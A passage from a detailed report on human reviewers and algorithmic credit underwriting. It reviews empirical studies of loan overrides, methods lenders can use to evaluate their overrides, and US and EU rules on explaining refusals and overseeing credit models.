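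Woo and colleagues argue that the staff interpreted the same information differently from the algorithm. But verification can also produce new information. An essay from Harvard D3 describes LendingClub staff contacting employers to confirm that applicants had the jobs they claimed. It also cites a 2010 case study in which half of the preapproved borrowers who needed verification dropped out because they didn't respond. The borrowers who remained may therefore have differed from those whom nobody checked. Woo and colleagues' result is stronger evidence for checking facts than for second-guessing a score. Because it concerns price increases, it also provides little evidence on approving people whom a system would refuse.

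### When conditions change

A model trained on past loans may fail when the economy changes suddenly. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, tested this with American auto loans made before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The lending arms of Nissan and Volkswagen automated more of their decisions above certain credit scores. At a score of 720, for example, the share of Nissan's loans that the system underwrote jumped by 16 percentage points. Borrowers just above and just below such a cutoff are otherwise similar, so a difference in their default rates can reveal the effect of automation.

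Among 179,968 loans near these lines, Khoei found no significant difference between human and automated underwriting before the pandemic. Afterward, automatically underwritten loans were 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within 12 months and 14.3 percentage points more likely within 36 months.

The second figure is surprisingly large, given that 2.7% of all these loans defaulted within 36 months. Crossing one of the lines changed the chance of automation by about 5 to 9 points in the main estimates. The method scales up the difference in defaults to account for this small change, so an effect of 14.3 points corresponds to a raw difference of roughly one point. The direction of the result seems more reliable than its size.

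A broader comparison gave a similar result. At lenders that fully automated underwriting, the 36-month default rate rose by 2.6 percentage points relative to lenders that also used people. The rise in early defaults was concentrated among borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores or loans that were large relative to the car's value.

Human underwriters responded to the pandemic by making smaller and shorter loans. Khoei suggests that they also anticipated layoffs in the worst-hit industries and discounted credit scores that relief programs had inflated. The loan data show the tighter terms but not the reasoning behind them. Automated loans carried higher interest rates after the pandemic began, which may account for some of their extra defaults. The gap in defaults later narrowed, probably because lenders updated their models.

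Lenders that used both methods moved only 2.6% of their loans from automated to human underwriting. Khoei attributes this to the difficulty of hiring and training underwriters quickly. A lender that wants human underwriters as a safeguard against unusual conditions therefore has to employ them and keep them in practice before those conditions arrive.

### Which cases suit a person?

Jansen and colleagues found that people did worst on difficult loans, while Khoei, and separately Costello and colleagues, found that people helped most with risky or opaque borrowers. These findings may be compatible, since a case can be difficult either because the file contains many figures that interact or because it lacks the figures that matter.

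Machines seem better at making calculations from the available data. The officers in Liu's study used only a fraction of the useful variables, and those in Chen and colleagues' study contributed 1.5% less when loans from other lenders complicated the calculation. People seem better when the data are missing, as with the opaque firms in Costello and colleagues' study, or out of date, as in the pandemic. This explanation fits the results, but the studies cover different countries and types of loan, and none was designed to test it.

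Reviewers with private information may not make better loans if they have a reason to misuse it. A loan officer from the same hometown as a borrower may know more about them, yet Chen and colleagues found that loans between such pairs did worse. *Unequal Uncertainty* cites evidence that most lender overrides were either no better than random or systematically favored groups that already had an advantage. Lenders therefore can't assume that more overrides mean better judgment.

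The studies also say little about whether explanations would improve overrides, because none of them compared reviewers who received reasons with reviewers who didn't.

| Study | What the person saw of the model | What the study compares |
|---|---|---|
| Jansen and colleagues | Nothing; each file went to a person or the machine | People alone and the machine alone |
| Liu | Nothing; the lender had no algorithm | Officers' decisions and a simulated rule |
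| Chen and colleagues | A report with the recommendation and proposed terms | Officers' decisions and the estimated result of following the system |
| Costello and colleagues | A credit score and a recommended credit line | Lenders with and without the right to adjust them |
| Woo and colleagues | Apparently the interest rate that the algorithm assigned | Similar borrowers with and without human verification |
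| Khoei | Only a partial view of the factors behind the system's recommendation | Human and automated underwriting before and after a shock |

One result from Chen and colleagues does suggest that explanations may play a role. Officers contributed about 0.5% less when they asked to see documents that the system had already processed, such as financial statements. Chen and colleagues treat these requests as a sign of distrust in the algorithm. But an officer who doesn't know how the system used a figure may also count it twice, as the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did with X-rays. The 0.5% difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included all the other factors. Experiments that change how reviewers engage with a recommendation, such as the one with loan officers in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), can test the role of explanations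 more directly.

### How can a lender measure its own overrides?

A lender can study its own overrides instead of relying on other lenders' results. It can save the system's original output before anyone changes it, along with the model version, the final decision and terms, and the reviewer's name. It should count corrections to wrong data separately, because they aren't overrides.

The lender needs one override rate for recommended approvals and another for recommended refusals. Suppose a system recommends approving 7,000 applicants and refusing 3,000. Reviewers refuse 350 of the first group and approve 300 of the second, so the override rates are 5% and 10%. The combined rate is 6.5%, but it would be the same if reviewers had refused 650 of the first group and approved none of the second.

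The 61% in Chen and colleagues' study is the share of approved loans that the system would have refused, not the override rate. Chinese privacy rules prevent the lender from keeping records of rejected applications, so nobody can calculate its override rate.

Next, the lender can compare the default rate on the 300 loans that reviewers approved against the system's advice with the rate the system predicted for them. The average approved loan is a poor comparison because these applicants had worse scores to begin with. Suppose the system predicted 28%, or 84 defaults, and 66 borrowers (22%) actually default. Chance alone would typically move the count by about eight, so the reviewers probably picked better-than-average applicants from those the system refused.

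The overrides still lost money. With the earlier example's gain of $2,000 per repaid loan and loss of $8,000 per default, the 234 good loans earn $468,000 and the 66 bad ones lose $528,000, for a net loss of $60,000. The reviewers can find the better risks in this group, but they approve too many applicants. The lender might ask for stronger evidence before an override, which would keep the benefit of the reviewers' judgment.

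Recording reviewers' reasons helps show which overrides work. Reviewers could choose a reason from a short list and add a note, and the lender could compare default rates by reason among applicants with similar scores. If loans approved because of "family support" default as often as the system predicted, that reason doesn't improve on the system's prediction. Lenders can also use free text. Chen and colleagues had three assistants label 2,000 officers' comments by topic, then trained a language model to classify the rest. Reviewers may write down a respectable reason for a decision they made on other grounds, but repayment data will tend to reveal which reasons don't predict repayment.

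Researchers could answer part of this question without waiting years. Liu suggests using days late, loan renewals and recovery times as outcomes, and comparing applicants whose risk scores fall just above and just below the system's cutoff. Both of the Chinese lenders assigned files to officers at random, so researchers can also compare officers fairly.

A lender could test whether overrides help overall by giving the power to override only to some reviewers, chosen at random, as Costello and colleagues did, and comparing profit per application between the two groups. A refused application counts as zero profit, so the comparison works even though nobody learns whether that applicant would have repaid.

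### What would random approvals cost?

Repayment records can't show whether the reviewers were right to refuse the 350 applicants the system would have approved, because those applicants never got loans to repay. This is known as the selective labels problem. The lender can find out by approving a small random sample of them anyway.

If p is the chance of default, each random approval costs the lender an average of $8,000 × p − $2,000 × (1 − p). Suppose the system estimates the 350 applicants' risk at 8%. If that estimate is right, each approval earns $1,200, and the reviewers have been rejecting profitable loans. If the reviewers are right and the true risk is 30%, each approval loses $1,000. Approving a random sample of 100 would easily distinguish the two rates, and would cost about $100,000 if the reviewers are right.

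Approving a sample of the applicants whom both the system and the reviewer refused would cost more. At a default risk of 35%, each approval loses an average of $1,500, so a sample of 200 would cost $300,000. It would estimate the default rate to within about 7 percentage points. Halving that margin would take 800 loans and cost $1.2 million.

The lender would spend less if it sampled mainly from applicants just past the cutoff. If their predicted risk is 24%, each approval costs $400 and a sample of 200 costs $80,000. Their results are also the most likely to change the lender's policy. If their default rate turned out to be 15%, the lender would earn an average of $500 on each. Approving the 3,000 it had been refusing each year, for example, would earn it $1.5 million a year. It could still include a few applicants further past the cutoff, as long as it recorded each applicant's chance of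 selection and weighted the results to match.

Borrowers can also be harmed. Someone who defaults on a loan that the lender expected to go bad may damage their credit record or lose their car. The lender can reduce this harm by keeping the sample loans small and leaving out people who clearly can't afford the payments. But small loans may be easier to repay than the ones applicants asked for, and the lender will learn nothing from the sample about the people it leaves out.

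## What must a lender tell an applicant it refuses?

A lender in the United States must tell an applicant its main reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a model made the decision. Lenders therefore already need a way to get reasons from their systems, but the law requires those reasons for the benefit of the applicant rather than the reviewer.

The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending, and from Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which governs the use of credit reports and scores, can also require a notice. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* explains that the ECOA notice is meant to make underwriting more transparent and protect against discrimination, while the FCRA notice is meant to alert consumers that negative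 information counted against them.

### Who must give reasons, and when?

Under the U.S. Code (2021), a lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant what it decided. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the regulator responsible for Regulation B, says in its official commentary on these notices, *Comment for 1002.9*, that an application is complete once the lender has all the information it normally considers.

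A lender that refuses an applicant can either send its reasons straight away or tell the applicant that they have a right to ask for them. In the second case, the applicant has 60 days to ask and the lender has 30 days to answer, according to the statutory text on OpenJurist. An applicant who asks on the last day could wait about 120 days after applying to learn the reasons.

The duty also applies when a lender offers much less money or much worse terms than the applicant asked for, unless the applicant accepts the offer. A lender need only notify larger businesses within a reasonable time, and must give written reasons only if they ask.

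A loan officer can trigger the duty to notify without meaning to. If someone asks informally what they might qualify for, and the officer replies that the lender wouldn't approve a mortgage because of a past bankruptcy, the CFPB counts that reply as refusing an application.

### What counts as specific?

A lender must give the specific, principal reasons for its refusal. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes Regulation B's rule that a lender can't just cite its internal standards or report that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

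Suppose a model refuses an applicant mainly because of two missed payments and card balances close to their limits. The lender would satisfy the rule by giving the reasons as "delinquent credit obligations" and "balances too high compared with credit limits", but not by saying only "You did not meet our credit criteria." Lenders often store short statements like the first two as reason codes, one for each factor that can lower a score.

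According to the CFPB commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored. The notice must include every principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car if that lowered the score, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. A lender can't cite an incomplete application as the reason if it had enough data to decide. The regulation doesn't set a number of reasons, but the commentary says that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

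A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". This omission may be harmless when the direction is obvious, but in a machine-learning model the same factor can help some applicants and hurt others. An applicant whose notice cites "number of accounts" may not know whether to open an account or close one.

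The commentary also lets lenders choose among several methods of selecting the principal reasons, and different methods can produce different reasons for the same applicant.

### Whose reasons, if a person and a system both took part?

The commentary has separate rules for decisions that combine a score with human judgment. Under these rules, the source of the reasons a lender gives depends on where the application failed.

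| How the lender came to refuse | What the reasons must describe |
|---|---|
| The system refused on the score | Factors in the score |
| The applicant passed on the score, but a reviewer refused | Factors the reviewer considered, even if the score also included them |
| The score fell in a middle band, and a reviewer then refused | Factors from both |
| A fixed rule refused automatically | The specific fact that triggered the rule, such as a bankruptcy |

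The second row covers overrides in which a reviewer refuses an applicant the system favored. The reviewer must be able to name what in the file led to the refusal. This requirement probably discourages some overrides based on prejudice or whim, but it may also discourage some good ones, when the reviewer has a sound suspicion that is hard to put into a notice.

The commentary doesn't directly address cases where the system recommends refusal and the reviewer agrees. The middle band seems the closest match, since both the score and the reviewer contributed to the result. If so, the lender would need to know what the reviewer looked at as well as what lowered the score, and a reviewer who simply accepted the recommendation would have no further reasons to give.

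### What does the credit report law add?

When a lender refuses someone partly because of a credit report, the U.S. Code requires the lender to disclose any credit score it used. The lender must also list up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. It must give the name and contact details of the agency that supplied the report, and explain that the agency didn't make the decision.

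The CFPB commentary states explicitly that these factors don't satisfy the ECOA, even though they look like reasons for the refusal. They explain the credit score, which may be only one input to the lender's decision. For example, an applicant with a score of 700 might have scored higher with a longer credit history, but the lender might have refused them because debt payments would take up 55% of their income. A notice that mentioned only the short credit history would mislead the applicant, who might wait two years and then receive the same refusal.

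The FCRA instead lets applicants check the underlying data by requesting a free copy of their credit file from the consumer reporting agency within 60 days. In comments to Congress, the National Consumer Law Center (2026), which advocates for low-income consumers, pointed out that the FCRA notice doesn't have to state reasons, and that lenders must send it only if they used a report from such an agency. It added that many courts don't let consumers sue over missing FCRA notices. Violations of these notice rules were among the most common the Federal Reserve found in its 2022 consumer compliance examinations of certain state banks.

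An applicant's rights can depend on where the lender got a piece of information. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of rental history. If a late-rent record came in a consumer report, the lender must identify the company that supplied the report. If the landlord supplied the record directly, the applicant can ask for the nature of the information. An official interpretation quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *Adverse Action Notices and Disclosures* allows the lender to answer "history of late rent payments" without naming the landlord. The ECOA duty to give reasons applies in both cases.

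### Which parts are binding?

The two statutes and Regulation B are binding law. The official commentary interprets the regulation, and a lender that follows it in good faith has legal protection if the interpretation is later found to be wrong. The CFPB also used circulars to tell enforcement agencies how it read the law, but these didn't create new duties.

Two of these circulars concerned complex models. In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB said that a lender must give specific reasons even if its model is too complicated or opaque to understand. In Circular 2023-03, it said that lenders may not rely on the checklist of common reasons on the government's sample forms if those reasons don't specifically and accurately describe why they refused the applicant.

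The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025, and the page for *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) now has only a notice that the content is archived. The National Consumer Law Center argues that the circulars' reasoning survives because the CFPB withdrew them as part of a mass withdrawal of guidance, not on their merits. The group is not neutral, but it seems to be right on the central point. The statute still requires specific reasons and the commentary still requires accurate ones, with no exception in either for models that are hard to interpret. Lenders have lost a statement of how the CFPB would apply those rules to machine learning, and the withdrawal may also signal that the agency is less willing to enforce them.

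The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, but on subjects other than notices to refused applicants. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) describes three main changes, effective July 21. The rule removed provisions supporting liability for disparate impact (harm to a protected group from a practice that looks neutral), narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted some lending programs for disadvantaged groups. The CFPB's summary of the final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, lists the same three subjects and doesn't mention notices.

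A lender's reason for refusing an applicant can be accurate but unfair. In November 2026, PYMNTS reported a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records used in underwriting can act as proxies in unfair lending, and linked the warning to Governor Michael Barr. A proxy is a feature that stands in for another, possibly a trait such as race that the lender isn't allowed to consider. A notice citing "rental history" could be specific and true without giving the applicant any hint that the record acted as a proxy. Someone would have to compare results across many applicants to find that out.

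### How precise does a reason have to be?

The 2023 circular banned inaccurate checklists and also called for specific reasons. In its example, reported by DSNews, a lender lowers a customer's credit limit because of spending data. Citing "purchasing history" would probably be too broad, and the lender would need to give more detail about the behavior that led to the cut.

Lenders can reasonably argue that the CFPB stretched the regulation by asking for more detailed reasons. The commentary accepts "length of residence", which is hardly more detailed than "purchasing history", and it doesn't require lenders to explain how a factor hurt the applicant. The sample forms in CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002* are part of Regulation B, and a lender that uses them properly meets its duty to give reasons. On this view, the CFPB should have sought public comment and changed the regulation instead.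 Another concern is that detailed reasons could reveal a valuable model or help people game it.

A lender may leave out how a factor affected its decision, but it must still name the right factor. If a model scores the number of cash advances a customer took in the last 90 days, "purchasing history" doesn't accurately describe that feature, so a notice that used the phrase would fall short under the commentary alone. Under the appendix, a lender also shouldn't tick the nearest item on the checklist if it isn't the factor the lender used, so doing that can't be "proper use" of the form.

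The lenders' argument is stronger when the model has no such narrow feature. If it combines 300 categories of spending into a single index and scores only the index, "purchasing history" may be a fair name for what the lender scored. To say which purchases lowered the index, the lender would have to explain how the factor worked, which the commentary doesn't require. But a lender could then make its reasons less informative by combining features before scoring them, which would defeat much of the purpose of the notice. The withdrawn circular would have discouraged this. Without it, the issue is more open, and a court might well decide it differently from the CFPB of 2023.

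### Colorado adds the data

From January 1, 2027, a Colorado law will require banks to disclose clearly when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). Banks will also have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct mistakes. Federal law mostly doesn't give applicants these protections.

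Applicants who see the data behind a refusal can find errors that the stated reasons don't reveal. An applicant who has never owned a car may accept "excessive obligations in relation to income" as a reason, but might immediately see the mistake in a record that lists a $410 monthly car payment. The FCRA already gives people access to their credit reports, but a lender's system may also use bank records, application data and figures that staff typed in.

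A full list of data may be hard to use, though. If a system has several hundred inputs, an applicant may not know which are worth checking, and some may be calculated values that an outsider would not understand. Reasons and data seem most useful together, since the applicant can use the reasons to find the entries that affected the decision.

Correcting an entry does little good unless someone reconsiders the decision. Colorado's original 2024 act, which lawmakers amended before it took effect, provided for both correction and an appeal, with human review of the appeal where technically feasible.

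### The European Union

European applicants have several overlapping rights, and the oldest comes from data protection law. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this phrase means in *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) on February 27, 2025.

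The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer a poor risk. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person couldn't understand them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

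This goes beyond what an American lender has to provide. "Length of residence" would satisfy Regulation B, whereas the kind of answer the Court suggested might be that three more years at the same address would have changed the rating. The second answer shows the direction and size of the effect. It can still mislead, since a change in address history might not be realistic and several other changes might also have worked.

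Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its methods were trade secrets. The Court held that a company can make this claim, but must give the information it wants to withhold to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's.

The ruling mainly concerns decisions made without meaningful human involvement, although the Court's earlier *SCHUFA* ruling extended that category to scores that lenders rely on heavily. The Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) applies whenever a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages. EU countries had to apply their national versions from November 20, 2026.

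Under the directive, a consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. They can also give their own view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. When a lender refuses a loan, it must tell the consumer that it used automated processing and that they can ask for a human assessment.

The right to respond may matter more than the explanation. A model can't take account of a hospital stay that isn't in its data. Often only the applicant can supply that fact, and a review gives them a chance to do so. Whether the lender then changes its decision will depend on its staff having the authority and information to depart from the system. The directive is too new for there to be evidence on this.

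Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have relied on a system that the act lists as "high-risk", such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness. It must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it may add most for mortgages, which the Consumer Credit Directive doesn't cover.

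The act originally set August 2, 2026, as the start date for Article 86. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for the group that includes credit scoring. Article 86 isn't one of those rules, but it depends on them to determine which systems count as high-risk, so a delay would probably leave it with little practical effect until they apply.

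### Why the notice is a poor guide for reviewers

A lender must send the applicant a notice only after it has decided, when the reviewer has already accepted or overridden the system's recommendation. Many systems could produce the reasons given in the notice along with the score, but the 30-day deadline gives lenders no incentive to show them to the reviewer before the decision.

Even if the reviewer sees the reasons in time, those reasons may not show whether the refusal is a mistake. Suppose two applicants are both refused for "delinquent credit obligations". One stopped paying their debts, while the other has always paid but has a credit report that includes a debt belonging to someone with the same name. Both notices are specific and accurately describe what the lender considered. The second applicant will probably spot the error at once, but a reviewer cannot tell the two cases apart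 without looking at the records behind them.

The notice lists factors that lowered the score, but it doesn't have to show how much each one mattered or what counted in the applicant's favor. A reviewer needs that information to avoid counting the same fact twice.

American lenders don't have to give reasons for approvals. Under the CFPB commentary, a lender can announce an approval just by handing over the card or the money. European consumers can ask for an explanation under the Consumer Credit Directive whether or not the lender refused them, but someone who has just received a loan seldom has a reason to ask. Yet wrong approvals can be more expensive than wrong refusals, because a bad loan usually costs more than a good one earns. A lender may give its reviewers reasons for every recommendation before they decide, but neither the ECOA nor the FCRA requires it to.

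## What must the lender's own staff be able to understand?

Other rules cover how lenders manage their models and supervise automated decisions, and these affect the validators who test a model and the reviewers who use it. American regulators expect someone in a large bank to understand each important model, but they don't require the bank to show reviewers why the model refused an applicant. The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring this, though the relevant duties may not apply to credit scoring until late 2027.

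### The American guidance on models

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) replaced their 2011 guidance on "model risk", the harm a bank can suffer from relying on models. The Federal Reserve published the new text as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2, and the OCC, which supervises national banks, issued it with Bulletin 2026-13.

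The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. It doesn't cover mortgage companies that aren't part of a banking organization.

The agencies define a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. Software that estimates default risk qualifies, but a fixed rule such as a 50% cap on the debt-to-income ratio doesn't. The agencies also excluded generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because both are new and changing quickly. The guidance therefore applies to a bank's machine-learning credit model but not to a language model that summarizes the file for the reviewer. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model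 risk leaves many questions unanswered* argued that this leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI themselves.

A bank normally validates a model before first using it. Validators check whether the design makes sense, compare the model's predictions with what happened, and keep monitoring it as conditions change. The guidance mentions interpretability only in connection with checking the design. Where a model's theory is hard to evaluate, the agencies suggest that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. A bank could therefore compare an opaque model with a simpler one instead of explaining how the opaque one works.

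The agencies also want "effective challenge", which means critical analysis of the model by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get it changed. For example, a validator might show that the model wrongly treats several credit checks in one week as a sign of distress. If a reviewer approves one applicant despite those checks, that is an override of a single result rather than effective challenge, and the guidance doesn't discuss it.

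Reviewers count as users of the model, and according to the Federal Reserve text, good use depends on "a clear understanding of a model's limitations". The text also suggests that users supplement the output with other information and give developers feedback. A lender could explain the limitations in a training session, for example by telling reviewers that the model has no information about medical emergencies. This would help them notice a missing fact, but not a wrong input or a strange inference in a particular file.

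The guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Examiners can also ask questions even when no rule dictates the answers. *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026) cited a Reuters report that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks hard questions about AI.

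### What a bank can learn about a model it bought

Many lenders buy their scores or models from other companies, which may keep the code, data and methods secret. The agencies still recommend that a bank understand a purchased model's design, development data and performance, and check whether it remains accurate.

A bank can check a purchased score's outcomes more easily than its design, because it can compare the scores with its own borrowers' repayments without seeing inside the model. The comparison has to cover the level of risk as well as the ranking of borrowers. In a 1997 OCC example, a score of 200 initially corresponded to 60 good accounts for every bad one, but later to only 30. The share of bad accounts at that score had risen from 1.6% to 3.2%, even though higher scores still meant safer borrowers.

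A similar change could make profitable loans lose money. In the earlier example, the lender broke even at a default risk of 20%. If the odds of default doubled for everyone, applicants with a predicted risk of 12% would have a true risk of about 21%. They would look acceptable even to a reviewer who saw the factors behind each score. Validators could find the problem by comparing predictions with defaults across many loans, so a lender still needs them when the system explains each decision.

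### What happened to the guidance on overrides?

In April 2026 the OCC also rescinded the OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), which had given banks much more direct advice about overrides. The 1997 guidance told bank management to understand its scoring models "thoroughly" and to review how overrides performed. It described three kinds:

- Policy overrides follow special rules that management sets for certain kinds of application.
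- Informational overrides rest on facts that the model lacks or has little of, such as large deposits at the bank or sufficient collateral.
- Intuitive overrides rest on "gut feeling".

A policy override in this sense may involve no judgment by the reviewer, so a bank that counted all three types together would learn little about its reviewers. The OCC wanted management to know the number and type of overrides and to measure the quality of each category. It also wanted banks to set maximum override rates and to watch the actual rates for signs that the model left out something important. If officers kept approving applicants because of their deposits, for instance, the bank might add deposits to the model.

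OCC examiners had found banks using models inconsistently, and American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models* reported that the agency was also concerned that frequent overrides could mean applying different standards to different applicants. The article added that a bank could violate fair-lending law by helping one applicant, but not others, improve their qualifications before staff entered the data. The override rate wouldn't reveal such help, because the system's recommendation would already reflect the improved application. The same risk seems to exist today when a loan officer helps some borrowers turn a Caution into an Accept.

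The 2011 guidance also recommended that banks evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how the overrides performed. It treated a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved results, as a sign that the model might need revision. The new guidance doesn't mention overrides. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that lists the rescissions, doesn't replace the 1997 advice either.

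Some of it may survive elsewhere. The 1997 guidance referred banks to the OCC's handbook on credit card lending for a description of override tracking reports, and the list of rescissions doesn't include that handbook. Banks can also track overrides as part of ordinary monitoring, and those that make money from good overrides have a reason to do so.

The agencies present the change as a move toward principles that each bank can adapt to its own risks. This is a reasonable aim, since a sensible maximum override rate for credit cards might be far too low for small-business loans. But the old guidance already allowed for such differences and didn't prescribe a maximum. Removing it seems to have saved banks little work and taken away the clearest official reason to check whether their reviewers' judgment was good. Smaller banks probably lost the most, because the 1997 guidance applied to every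 national bank and the new guidance is aimed at the largest.

### The OCC's framework for newer systems

On November 4, 2026, the OCC partly filled the gap on generative and agentic AI with a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new term for AI, following an executive order that fall, and doesn't refer here to machines that surpass people.

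The OCC's framework covers credit decisions, among other uses. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes two kinds of human control. A "human in the loop" reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it, as a loan reviewer does. A "human on the loop" monitors the system and can step in, as a manager might when the system decides loans by itself. The OCC suggests that the amount of human involvement could depend on how serious the consequences are, how independently the system acts and whether the bank can reverse the action.

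How advanced a system is matters less than what it is allowed to do. The OCC (2026) gives the example of a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions, which might be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. By that standard, a basic system that refuses loans by itself could deserve closer supervision than a complex one that only advises a reviewer. But if the reviewer always follows the advice, the two systems have much the same effect on applicants.

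Explainability is one of several factors a bank may consider when it classifies the risk of a use. The OCC also acknowledges that a system's opacity can make an outcome harder to explain. But it doesn't describe its framework for bank examiners as a set of expectations for banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), banks don't have to assess themselves against it.

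On November 23, Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, said the OCC's framework didn't address the risk of models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). Evan LeFlore, who directs the group's work on AI, questioned how a bank could call its processes credible if it couldn't explain a refusal, though he gave the OCC some credit for addressing AI at all. In a report the week before, the group had called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI and for independent audits of lending models.

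The OCC holds that AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations, so a framework for examiners doesn't need to repeat them. This answers part of the criticism, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act already entitles most refused consumers to specific reasons. It is less convincing on enforcement, because examiners looking for weak explanations need some idea of what a good one contains, and the framework appears to offer little help with this.

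Phillip Basil, also of Better Markets, made two further criticisms. He said the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks. This seems too strong, since Morrison Foerster's summary includes a section on how boards and senior managers may assign responsibility for AI, although "may" is weaker than the principle Basil wanted. He also said the OCC is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. He has a point, because the framework tells examiners that banks needn't define a separate appetite for AI risk but also suggests that the board may establish one.

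Neither side of this dispute discusses reviewers much. Better Markets wants explanations for applicants, and the OCC wants a suitable level of human involvement. A bank could provide both and still ask its reviewers to approve or reject the system's recommendations without showing them the reasons.

### What the mortgage buyers require

Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae can impose rules by contract on any lender that sells them loans, including mortgage companies that the banking agencies don't regulate. Freddie Mac did this in Bulletin 2025-16, issued in December 2025. The bulletin requires lenders and loan servicers that use AI or machine learning to have policies for identifying, measuring and managing the risks, to make people responsible for those risks, and to keep monitoring their systems. These duties fall on the company as a whole, and a lender could apparently meet them without showing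 underwriters the reasons for any particular result.

Fannie Mae's instructions on Desktop Underwriter apply more directly to the underwriter handling the file, but they call for checks on the data, which the underwriter can do without knowing how the system weighed it.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act's high-risk category covers credit scoring for loans to individuals, but not for loans to companies, and it excludes fraud detection systems. Two of the duties that apply to high-risk systems concern the people who use them.

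Article 13 requires the company that develops the system (the provider) to make it transparent enough for the lender to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

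Article 14 deals with human oversight. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of any available tools for doing so;
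- decide in a particular case not to use the system, or to disregard or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, the lender must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A lender that builds its own system also has the duties of a provider.

The act doesn't explicitly require that reviewers see reasons for each file. A provider could cite the words "as appropriate and proportionate" to argue that a good manual, a calibrated probability and a clear statement of what the model leaves out are enough for a reviewer to interpret a 31% default risk correctly.

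The opposite reading seems stronger for a system whose output decides whether someone gets a loan. Article 14 covers the ability to disregard the output "in any particular situation", and a reviewer needs some way to recognize those situations. A manual describes the model in general, and a warning about automation bias covers the risk of agreeing too often, but neither helps reviewers tell which of the day's 40 recommendations is wrong. A provider might help them by giving reasons, showing the input data or flagging uncertain cases. The article seems to require something specific to the case but doesn't specify what.

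These duties are among the high-risk rules that the European Commission has proposed to postpone, so they may not apply to credit scoring until December 2027.

### When the score is already the decision

European data protection law can affect reviewers sooner. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21), decided on December 7, 2023, the Court of Justice limited lenders' ability to avoid this restriction by having an employee sign every refusal.

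SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving SCHUFA's score, and the person asked the agency what the score was based on. SCHUFA explained in general terms how its scoring worked but kept the details secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

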